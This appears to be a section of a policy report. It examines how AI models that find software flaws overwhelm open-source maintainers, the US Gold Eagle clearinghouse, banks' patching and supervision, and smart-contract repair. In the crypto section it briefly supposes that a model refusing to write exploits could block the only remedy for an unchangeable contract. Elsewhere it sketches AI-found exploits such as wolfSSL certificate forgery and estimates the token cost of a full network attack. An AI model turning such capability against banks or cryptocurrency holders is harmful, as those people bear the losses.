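A deadline speeds up a repair only if somebody has time to do the work. Parcel's four volunteers could manage one report a month, but some projects now receive several a day, because anyone with an AI model can search public code for flaws. Luta Security, a consultancy that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, compared a disclosure program that can't process what it receives to "an organism without a digestive system". Many people who handle these reports think that people to fix flaws are now scarcer than capable AI models. If they are right, giving Mythos to another thousand organisations would produce many more reports but few more patches.

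### From candidate to patch

Project Glasswing offers the best test of this view because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The count starts in November 2025 and includes flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, but not those that Glasswing's partners find in their own products.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 | What the number includes |
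|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Everything the models suspected, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 that a firm had confirmed and 3,225 that went straight to maintainers |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
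| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which the project has released a fix |
| Installed | Unpublished | |

The firms reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. They judged 94% of the suspected flaws they reviewed to be real. That rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 they haven't reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. "Real" also covers flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

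About one in eight reported flaws has a known patch, and the backlog is growing. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 more flaws a day while maintainers released about three patches a day, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

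Some of those 4,458 don't need a patch, because they are false alarms or bugs that nobody intends to fix. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. In May it also said that most reports were still well within their 90 days. That explanation no longer holds, because by November every report in the May total was more than five months old, and old and new reports together still had only 629 patches.

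Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average doesn't rule out a backlog of years, because it can include only flaws that have already been patched. At the time, those were 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The other 455 may have been harder to fix or belonged to busier projects.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026) found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patches but its detailed ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, so Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were valid. The withdrawals are weak evidence for that doubt, because Anthropic also withdraws entries when it edits and refiles them,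 according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The gap between 421 and 202 is more troubling, and is a good reason to treat the later total of 629 as approximate.

Maintainers could use only a small part of the head start that Glasswing gave them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Anthropic's latest count, from about the same time, showed that seven in eight of the reported flaws still had no known patch. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks but may not find flaws equally well, so attackers may not discover all of these soon. Still, at the rate maintainers were patching, another month of restriction would have allowed only about a hundred more patches.

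### The load on maintainers

Maintainers spend some of their time rejecting incorrect reports. The Mythos Preview scan of curl reported five vulnerabilities. By Garrity's account, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. curl had already stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because it received so many worthless AI-written ones, according to a post by Bachmeyer (2026) on an open-source security mailing list. Bachmeyer added that many projects now discard AI-written reports without replying.

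As the models improved, the volume of reports became the main problem. In October Michael Aiello, a security executive at OpenAI, said that most AI-written reports probably described real bugs, but that maintainers couldn't sort through hundreds to find the critical ones. Otto (2026) reported in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that some maintainers had stopped accepting such reports. Several maintainers also asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

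Unreliable severity ratings make it harder to choose what to fix first. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. A volunteer who relies on Claude's ratings will therefore treat nearly every flaw as urgent. Earlier, in May, outside reviewers examined 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62% of them.

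Duplicate reports were already arriving daily on the Linux kernel's security list in the spring. Anthropic lowered its totals in November after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes a similar case in OpenSSL, where Aisle had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. The longer a finding waits for review, the more likely someone else is to report or fix it first, so Anthropic's queue of unchecked candidates will probably produce more duplicates.

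Secrecy adds work to each of these reports. Developers who keep a flaw private can't ask the rest of the project for help, and Bachmeyer argued that the extra work can delay the patch. In April another developer on the list, Jeremy Stanley, was "sorely tempted" to give up secrecy for flaws found with AI. Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree. For them, the workload has become a reason to publish early, separate from any worry that attackers already know the flaw.

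### Money, staff and AI-written patches

Suppose Parcel's volunteers have eight free evenings a week between them, and ten AI-written reports arrive each week, half of them false or duplicates. Checking a report takes one evening, and writing and testing a patch takes three. If the volunteers try to check every report first, they use all eight evenings, leave two reports unread and patch nothing.

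Now suppose an outside firm removes the bad reports and writes up the other five so clearly that the volunteers can read each one in a quarter of an evening. That leaves them almost seven evenings a week, enough to patch two of the five new flaws. If someone also supplies tested patches that take one evening each to review, the volunteers can deal with all five without any change in their access to the model.

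AI developers have begun to pay for this kind of help. Anthropic hired the six firms and is working with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort their reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, in which human experts check the model's work, had developed and tested 661 patches by late October, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them, or 69%. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, fewer than half of AI-written patches passed every check. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the flaws were different and nobody has said whether maintainers rejected the other 203 patches or hadn't reached them yet.

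Free scanning can also add to maintainers' workload. Anthropic's free scanner sends open-source projects reports that no person has checked (EconoTimes, *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow*, 2026). Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, presumably to get them sooner, but volunteers with little time may prefer to wait for checked ones.

Organisations patch flaws much faster when their own staff maintain the code. A single version of Firefox included fixes for all 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says these customers were faster than open-source projects mostly because they were fixing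 their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers.

So companies using a public model patched about 30 times as many flaws a day as open-source maintainers did with Anthropic's reports. This is good evidence that repair capacity matters more than access to the strongest model, although the company hasn't published how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and less serious flaws are usually quicker to fix.

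The view best fits heavily searched code such as the Linux kernel, where another organisation with Mythos would mostly find flaws that others have already reported. It fits badly where nobody has looked, as with the town council's program from 2009. Access can also help organisations fix flaws. According to Anthropic, many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before they release it, which makes some reports unnecessary.

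### Gold Eagle

On July 14, 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to reduce duplicated work on flaws found with AI. The Treasury houses it, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary. Reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, where software is supposed to check them, merge duplicates and rank the rest. CERT/CC, the university's coordination centre, then receives the results and may take them to the makers of the affected software.

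A flaw in Parcel would therefore go to the volunteers for repair, but it is less clear who else would learn of it. The White House (2026) promised to share information about threats and repairs with defenders in the federal government and the private sector, but didn't say who qualifies. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute findings without leaking them.

Katie Moussouris, Luta Security's chief executive, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that a clearinghouse would be valuable if it confirmed findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She doubted it could stop people from scanning the same code, because researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked and reporting straight to maintainers. She also said CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts.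 If so, Gold Eagle would shorten the volunteers' queue by creating another at the university, where reports could wait for weeks or months.

Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought the government would be more useful later in the process, telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. This seems the most promising part of the plan. Officials know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so they, unlike a volunteer maintainer, can tell a water company which of fifty patches to install first.

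Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that protects AI-written code, thought the government did not need to step in and should instead restore CISA's staff and partnerships. Industry has started several coordination projects of its own: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that CISA said Gold Eagle would supplement such efforts rather than replace them. Unless they all share their findings, though, a maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from each of them.

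Companies also have a legal reason not to report their vulnerabilities. A lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that a bank that submits its vulnerabilities could face regulators or lawsuits.

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. There are still no public figures for how many reports it has handled, duplicates it has removed or patches it has helped release. Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

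### One store of unpatched flaws

A clearinghouse has to keep the flaws it receives until somebody fixes them. Moussouris asked why attackers would break into more than a thousand separate projects and companies if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". A thief who copied the clearinghouse's collection would get confirmed flaws, already ranked by importance, without needing a capable AI model.

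The number of unpatched flaws the thief would get depends on how quickly makers fix them. The average number in the store is the number that arrive each day times the average number of days each stays unpatched. If 20 arrive a day and makers take 30 days to patch each one, the store holds about 600, compared with 2,400 if patches take 120 days. The shortage of maintainers slows patching and so makes the store more dangerous.

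The fingerprints that Anthropic publishes for unpatched flaws can't be used to recognise duplicate reports, because any change to a flaw's description produces a completely different fingerprint. Two people's reports of the same flaw therefore wouldn't match. A clearinghouse needs the details of the flaws themselves to tell which reports are duplicates.

The Treasury, which houses the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, is vulnerable to intruders. In November its bureau FinCEN took some systems offline after a cyber incident, as Arghire (2026) reported in *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*. Nothing connects that incident to Gold Eagle, whose reports go to Carnegie Mellon rather than to FinCEN.

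Gold Eagle isn't the only such target. Anthropic must hold details of several thousand unpatched flaws, and its outside firms have many of them too. A theft would do the most harm if it exposed flaws that are hard to find, because attackers with a good model may soon find the easy ones themselves. A clearinghouse could limit the damage by accepting only flaws that need national coordination, such as one in code that dozens of manufacturers use, and leaving the rest with the makers of the affected products. Lorenc expects most people to use it that way anyway.

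### Repairs that take longer

Once makers release patches, other people have to install them. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June and then 622 in July, CyberScoop reported. If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something a hospital relies on, the chance of at least one breakage would be about 19% with 206 fixes and 46% with 622. The true risk is lower because no hospital runs every Microsoft product, but it grows with the number of fixes. Skipping tests to save a few days therefore becomes riskier, at the same time as attackers give people more reason to hurry.

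A hospital can reduce that risk by installing the most urgent patches first and testing the others on a few machines. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 495 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Almost a third were in systems for managing websites, and nearly 14% were in network edge devices, such as those that connect an office to the internet. A hospital that uses such products could reasonably patch them first.

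Coordinating the release of a patch also takes time. A research organisation that works with OpenAI found a vulnerability in PHP, a language many websites run on. Aiello said OpenAI worked with the PHP Foundation to confirm the problem and develop a fix, then with a broad group of organisations to get the patch to the people who run the affected systems. He admitted the process hadn't gone perfectly.

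Some systems can't be patched quickly. Operators of custom-built industrial equipment may have to protect it another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet. Developers of open-source programs may no longer support old versions that people still rely on. Some users write their own patches for these versions, and a clearinghouse could at least tell other users that the patches exist.

Encryption software can be especially slow to repair because it is built into so many products. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates devices use to recognise genuine websites. A criminal could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. wolfSSL's developers had released a patch by the time Anthropic described the flaw in May, and Anthropic held back its full technical analysis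 for some weeks more. But if only one in a hundred devices never receives the patch, tens of millions will remain without it.

wolfSSL's developers could at least correct their own code. A weakness in an encryption method itself would be much harder to deal with, because every program that used the method would need a different one. A bank couldn't simply switch, since its customers' devices would have to support the new method first, and an eavesdropper who had recorded old messages might still be able to read them. A 30-day or 90-day deadline makes little sense when the change takes years. Permanent silence is no better, since nobody would know to begin. The finder of such a weakness could tell people which method to abandon, and publish the attack only after most of them had done so.

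## Banks and payment systems

A bank often has to repair software while its customers are using it. Parcel's users can stop sending files for an evening, but a large bank that stops processing payments may leave people unable to buy food. The bank also depends on software that other companies wrote, and it can't patch it until those companies release a fix.

Core systems, the programs that record accounts and balances, can be decades old, and some run on products whose makers no longer issue patches. Such systems are hard to secure because their designers often gave little thought to security, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Old code used to be safer in one way, because few attackers could read the programming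 languages. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warn that AI models can find and exploit flaws in code written in those languages too. They add that AI is less effective against software made for a single customer, so old systems may keep some of that protection.

Banks write much of their own software and keep the code private. Anthropic can't find flaws in that code by scanning open-source projects, so each bank has to look for them itself.

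Banks usually change core systems at quiet times, perhaps for three hours early on a Sunday, so a patch that arrives on Monday may have to wait. They are cautious because even an ordinary fault can spread. Adrian and colleagues cite an outage in February 2025 at TARGET, which settles payments between euro-area banks, and a technical fault in 2023 at CHAPS, which handles large payments in Britain. Both disrupted services that other banks relied on, though neither was an attack.

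### One flaw in three banks

Suppose Parcel's volunteers release the patch for their missing length check on day 0, and criminals have a working exploit on day 1. Three invented banks use Parcel's code. Alder Bank runs Parcel on its own file server and installs patches within two days. It also buys card-payment software from a supplier that has built Parcel's code into its product. Birch Bank uses the same card software but takes 20 days to install any patch. Cedar Bank pays the supplier to run its card payments on the supplier's servers. The supplier needs 40 days to add the volunteers' patch to its product and test it.

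If the supplier takes *S* days, the bank takes *B* days and the exploit appears on day *x*, the bank is exposed for *S* + *B* − *x* days.

| Where Parcel's code runs | Supplier's days | Bank's days | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's file server | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Alder's card payments | 40 | 2 | 41 |
| Birch's card payments | 40 | 20 | 59 |
| Cedar's card payments | 40 | 0 | 39 |

Alder is very good at patching, but its card payments are still exposed for 41 days. Halving Alder's own time would reduce that to 40 days, while halving the supplier's time would reduce it to 21 and cut the exposure of each of the other two banks by 20 days. A Mythos account at Alder would do little to shorten the exposure unless Alder could use it to help the supplier. Alder could disconnect the card system, but then its customers couldn't pay by card.

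Alder may not know that its card software contains Parcel. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may not include the suppliers' own suppliers or the open-source code inside their products. Birch's slowness also hurts Alder, because Alder's customers can't pay Birch's customers while Birch is offline.

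### Why shared flaws worry financial authorities

Suppose that five banks each have a 2% chance of an outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same month is about three in a billion. If the only cause is a flaw in a shared component that stops all five banks at once, the chance is 2%, or about once in four years. The average number of outages is the same in both cases, but in the second, having accounts at two of the banks doesn't protect a customer from losing access to their money.

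Adrian and colleagues consider this the main danger. They expect AI mainly to find flaws in shared software faster and use them against many institutions at once, rather than to invent new kinds of attack. A long outage could then become a financial problem, since a bank that can't receive payments may run short of cash to make its own. They want authorities to rehearse such outages together with the resulting shortage of funds, supervise large cloud and AI suppliers more closely, and make banks limit how far an intruder can move after breaking in. They also ask for faster, standardised incident reports, so that a supervisor can recognise the same flaw at several banks.

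They argue that authorities can't rely only on keeping a few models away from attackers. They also worry about poorer countries, where banks often buy custom software from small suppliers that patch slowly. Computing power is scarce there, and they would use it first to find flaws in this custom software. That seems a better use of a powerful model than scanning Linux again, since many people are already searching it for flaws.

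Individual banks have little financial incentive to search shared software for flaws. Suppose finding and confirming a flaw costs $50,000, and the flaw would cost each of 20 banks an average of $10,000. Together the banks would be $150,000 better off after paying for the search, but any bank that paid for it alone would lose $40,000. Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, use similar reasoning to argue for coordinated scanning and information-sharing. They want defenders to get new models before attackers do, and suggest that operators of the most important payment systems help test models before release.

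They also estimated that, at spring prices, a full attack using 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest. The Mythos Preview estimate is probably too high. At that model's prices, it implies that the model wrote between a quarter and three quarters of the tokens, but an agent working through a network mostly rereads earlier text, which is cheaper to process. AISI put the cost of a run of the same length at about $85 with Claude Opus. Even the highest of these estimates is too low to deter someone who hopes to rob a bank.

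The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) examines what happens when a bank learns of too many serious flaws at once. Staff normally assess each flaw and fix the most dangerous first. If hundreds look critical, the assessments cause delay, and minor flaws stay open for months. An attacker may then combine several minor flaws into one serious route into the bank. The ESRB expects attackers to benefit more in the short to medium term and defenders in the long term. Smaller banks will probably struggle most, because even a bank with few customers needs some specialists and security tools.

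The ESRB's figures come mainly from AISI's undefended test network, where models from late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average and the newest could complete all of it. These figures are good evidence of rapid progress, but not of how the models would do against a well-run bank. The ESRB also describes a scenario in which criminals put one bank out of business and bankrupt several cryptocurrency firms, but gives no probability for it.

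The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) says there is not yet a fully effective way to reduce the risks from AI that can find and exploit software flaws, and calls for coordinated work by AI developers, software makers, open-source maintainers, banks and authorities. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, is calmer in tone. It reviews how authorities in 11 jurisdictions have responded, finds that most are applying existing rules with more urgency rather than writing new ones for AI, and supports that approach. The two disagree less than they seem to, because existing rules mostly cover what each bank should do itself, while the ESRB is worried about flaws that no single bank can fix.

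Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. The same figures show that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that CISA considered critical in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The figures cover all kinds of organisations, so they don't show whether banks patch better than others. The typical listed flaw still took days to be exploited, so the attack data don't fully support the paper's statement that the time from discovery to exploitation has shrunk from weeks to minutes.

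### Which banks got the models

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named in April 2026. The ESRB says early access went mainly to institutions in the United States, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI initially offered its restricted model to institutions in the EU. Euro-area banks therefore had to prepare for attacks using a kind of model they couldn't test.

Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for wide access to the AI. Payments are a good reason to agree with him. If JPMorganChase finds and fixes its own flaws but a German bank it trades with can't, the American bank may still lose money when the German one goes offline. The objection is that every additional bank with access has employees whose accounts criminals could steal to use the AI themselves.

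Europeans also looked for alternatives. BNP Paribas, a large French bank, worked with Mistral, which the ESRB calls the only prominent AI developer headquartered in the EU. A French model would free the bank from American export controls, but it would improve the bank's security only if it were good at finding flaws. In May OpenAI said it would extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments and EU bodies, according to Crisanto and colleagues. They also cite a report from that month that Anthropic would tell the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities around the world, about flaws Mythos had found.

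When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, the new members included the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Thousands of banks could benefit if Swift fixed flaws in its software, whether or not they had access. Some new members were in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, but the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) noted that not every EU country had access yet.

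Reports about British banks conflicted. Crisanto and colleagues reproduce a Financial Times list of 14 countries new to the program, which does not include the United Kingdom. British organisations may already have had access, or they may still have been waiting. By September, some British financial firms had described the results of using frontier models for defence to their regulator, which named neither the firms nor the models.

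The export controls of June 12 ended this first expansion after ten days. Two weeks later the US government let about 100 American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again, but their European competitors had to wait. The ESRB concluded that EU institutions could not assume they would get early access to future models. APRA, Australia's bank supervisor, calls this "sovereign access" risk, meaning that a foreign government's decision could disable a service that a bank relies on.

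The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by September 10. The EU got access after a three-month delay, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA can learn what such a model does and warn banks about it, but it can't search a bank's private code unless the bank shares that code.

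By December the exclusion was much weaker. A euro-area bank can now apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI, though testing attacks on interbank transfers with Mythos still requires the review involving the US government. It can also run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which no foreign government can switch off. Since April, the dispute has shifted from whether European banks can get a capable model at all to mostly who can take it away.

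### How fast supervisors want banks to patch

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had already told them in the spring to use their existing AI tools to search for flaws, even minor ones. This was sensible advice for banks without Mythos, because attackers can combine minor flaws.

In a July 7 letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board told the banks' chief executives to "accelerate vulnerability and patch management at scale" and to send the ECB an action plan by October 31 (Buch, 2026). Buch said banks should start with internet-facing equipment, make sure they have enough staff for larger and more frequent batches of patches, and write faster emergency repairs into their contracts with suppliers. To give banks more time, the ECB postponed its annual technology questionnaire from September to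 February.

Buch didn't set a number of days. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, is the legal basis for much of the letter. In July the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggested how financial firms of all sizes might apply it to AI. Firms could install patches automatically on high-risk systems and later do the same for backup systems, which attackers could otherwise exploit after the main ones are patched. These examples don't add to what DORA requires.

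In a joint statement in May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could work as fast as AI-driven attacks. They warned that firms that had neglected basic security were increasingly exposed. An industry group that the Bank of England co-chairs has issued voluntary guidance in which it expects repair times to fall from weeks to days and sometimes to hours, Crisanto and colleagues report. According to UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications financial stability* (2026), the Bank of England confirmed in its July report that a consultation is coming on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, so binding rules may follow.

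US bank regulators have asked for less. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress in June that AI had greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws in banking. She favored letting banks choose how to adopt AI and wanted regulators to review their own approaches. New York's financial regulator published guidance in May on reducing exposure and detecting attacks. CISA's deadlines for fixing exploited flaws don't apply to private banks.

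Supervisors have good reason not to set a single deadline for installing patches. Three days is too long for an internet-facing server that criminals are already attacking, and may be too short for the system that records every customer's balance. But it is hard to check whether a bank has followed an instruction to "accelerate" patching. Supervisors could ask each bank for the median time it takes to install urgent patches, separately for internet-facing and core systems, and publish the combined figures. Comparing a bank's reports over time would show whether its patching had sped up by much.

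### Where speed conflicts with testing

Security rules require banks to test and approve changes and assess their risks, and the ESRB acknowledges that these steps can delay defences against fast-moving attacks. It also gives a good reason to keep these steps. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to the 500 largest American companies alone.

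Whether a bank should test a patch before installing it depends on the patch and the system. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping payments for a day, a week of testing lowers that to 0.2%, and a successful attack would stop payments for five days. If *p* is the chance of such an attack during the week, the expected downtime is 0.02 days if the bank installs the patch at once, and 0.002 + 5*p* days if it tests first. Installing at once is better when *p* is above 0.36%.

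Most flaws in a bank's internal systems probably fall below that threshold, because attackers never use the great majority of vulnerabilities and can't easily reach an internal server. An internet-facing flaw that criminals are already exploiting is probably well above it. The ECB's instruction to start with internet-facing systems therefore makes sense even for a bank that takes outages very seriously.

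A reliable way to undo a patch changes the result more than faster testing would. If the bank can restore the old version in an hour instead of a day, a bad patch does a twenty-fourth of the damage, and the threshold falls from 0.36% to 0.015%. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest combining automatic patching with automated tests, monitoring and rollback plans. But if a faulty patch has recorded thousands of payments wrongly, reinstalling the old version won't correct the balances.

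Banks would also have to change their patching schedules. The table shows the average wait for a patch that arrives at a random time, if staff test it and then install it in the next scheduled period.

| Testing time | One period a week | One period a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 7.5 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 day | 4.5 days | 1.5 days |

If AI cuts testing from four days to one, the bank saves three days. It could save as much time by allowing changes every night, even if testing still took four days. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, argues for patching outside the usual periods and for treating some planned downtime as responsible security rather than failure. Customers might accept a ten-minute card outage at 3 am on a Wednesday if the bank told them why. Supervisors would also have to accept it, and some of their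 rules penalise interruptions.

None of this shortens the supplier's 40 days. Buch holds banks fully accountable for services they outsource, which gives them a reason to press suppliers for quick repairs. A large bank can negotiate for quick repairs in its contract, while a small one may have to accept the standard terms, but neither has a contract with Parcel's volunteers. The European Supervisory Authorities can question the most important technology suppliers directly, and in 2027 they plan to examine how well those suppliers have prepared for AI attacks. That could help all of a supplier's customers at once, but by then attackers will have had a model like K3.1 Pro for months.

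### Whether access has made banks safer

There is no good public evidence that access to a restricted model has made any bank measurably safer. JPMorganChase has had access to one since April, but banks don't normally publish the flaws in their private code or how quickly they fix them. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Mythos Preview relied on published vulnerabilities in products, so its method can't show whether private bank software has become safer. The absence of a successful attack wouldn't show that either, because attacks in general hadn't surged by early November.

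The best evidence about financial firms is the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review published in September. Firms that had tried frontier models for security said they could find weaknesses much faster than before, and faster than they could respond to them. Even after experts had discarded many false or unimportant findings, the rest put considerable pressure on the people who write, test and install fixes. The review gives no count of flaws found or fixed, and relies on what firms told their regulator.

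A bank that learns of 500 more flaws and fixes 50 of them is somewhat safer, but the list of the other 450 would be very useful to a thief. Access has probably helped some banks in this limited way, and more banks have probably benefited from repairs that Microsoft, Cisco and other Glasswing members made to shared products. Supervisors could measure the effect by having the same testers attack a group of banks before and after they get a model, and comparing the results with those from banks that didn't get one.

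### Knowing one's own systems

Firms in the FCA's review said the value they got depended more on their own tools, controls and staff than on which model they used. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises discussions in an information-sharing forum for the sector, makes the weaker claim that the benefit may depend as much on the harness as on the model. It also says model access alone is unlikely to provide a reliable defence.

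A model may find one flaw in a program that Alder Bank switched off last year and another in the program that approves card payments. Somebody has to tell the model which flaw matters, or work that out afterwards. Alder knows which server runs which program and what would stop working without it, while an attacker has to discover this during the break-in. Firms told the FCA that they had begun to rank flaws by the service an attacker could interrupt, as well as by each flaw's severity score.

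But the firms making this claim already had a capable model. Their claim may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow that a weaker model would be enough. In the experiments with different harnesses, good tools didn't always make up for a weaker model. An excluded bank's knowledge of its own systems is a good reason for it to start work with whatever model it can get, but doesn't mean that the bank has lost nothing by being excluded.

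The model works better if the bank gives it source code, network plans and details of its defences, but this material would also be valuable to a thief. The European Supervisory Authorities advise firms to keep source code confidential because AI can search leaked code for flaws. The Bank of England describes firms that withhold their most sensitive code or run the model in a separate copy of their systems. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't have to send this material to an outside developer. It may also save some engineering work by adapting open-source harnesses, including one from the payments company Visa.

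### The cost of protection

Banks have complained about the cost of AI protection. Aldasoro and colleagues report signs that defenders will need to spend more on computing, because they must constantly detect cheaper and more frequent attacks, while an attacker pays only for the attempts. Investors seemed less sure that security spending would rise. Shares in several security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, perhaps because investors expected customers to do more of their security work themselves with AI.

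A large bank would probably spend more on repairing flaws than on using the model to find them. Suppose it has 100 million lines of code at ten tokens a line. Having Mythos 5.2 read all of it would cost about $8,000 once, or $400,000 for 50 readings, before the cost of the model's answers. If the search finds 1,000 real flaws and each takes an engineer three days to fix and test at $800 a day, the repairs would cost $2.4 million. These figures are invented, but the model's price would have to be several times higher before finding the flaws cost more than repairing them.

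The complaint is more convincing from a small bank. It may have little code of its own, but it still needs someone who can judge the findings, tools to monitor its network and time to answer its supervisor's questions. If those cost $500,000 a year, a bank with 10,000 customers pays $50 per customer, while a bank with 10 million pays five cents. OpenAI's subsidies for community banks reduce the price of the model but not the cost of the staff. Several small banks could share a team, as the ESRB suggests in its proposal to extend existing industry projects to AI. Because many small banks buy the same software, that team could also press the supplier to finish its patch in under 40 days.

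## Cryptocurrency and smart-contract software

A bank that notices a fraudulent payment can often freeze the money or get it back. Cryptocurrency has no central office that can cancel a transfer once the network has recorded it, so a thief usually keeps what they steal. Stealing it can also take fewer steps. A flaw in other software may leak only a password, and the thief then has to work out what the password opens, while a flaw in a program that holds cryptocurrency may let the thief take the money directly. Much of this software is also public, so thieves and its developers can give an AI model the same code.

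Many of these programs are smart contracts, which are stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. A smart contract carries out trades, loans or payments automatically, with no employee to question an odd request. Smart contracts secure more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). In November 2025 a thief took over $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies, because its code rounded some amounts in the wrong direction, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues.

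### Repairing code that nobody can change

Code deployed on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, is permanent, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*. If a contract has no built-in way to change its rules, even its developer can't correct it. The developer can publish a corrected copy and ask users to move their money there, but thieves also learn from that request that the old contract is worth robbing.

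Sometimes a contract's developers can't be reached. In October 2025, AI agents run by Xiao and colleagues found flaws in two contracts that people were using. The developers of one didn't reply to a warning. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with a security group, an anonymous volunteer took the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the other contract's developer, and four days after the discovery a thief exploited the same flaw and took about $1,000. A 90-day disclosure deadline would have been useless in both cases.

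The volunteer had to exploit the flaw before a thief did. Aisle's founder advises fixing flaws, which isn't possible in a contract that can't be changed. A model that refuses to write exploits may therefore block the only remedy available.

An upgradeable contract is much easier to fix. Users send requests to a permanent contract, which passes them to a second contract containing rules that administrators can replace. A repair therefore protects every user at once, but anyone who steals the administrators' keys can also install new rules. Some projects delay each change by a few days so that users who distrust it can withdraw their money. During the delay, attackers can read the corrected code while the flawed code is still running.

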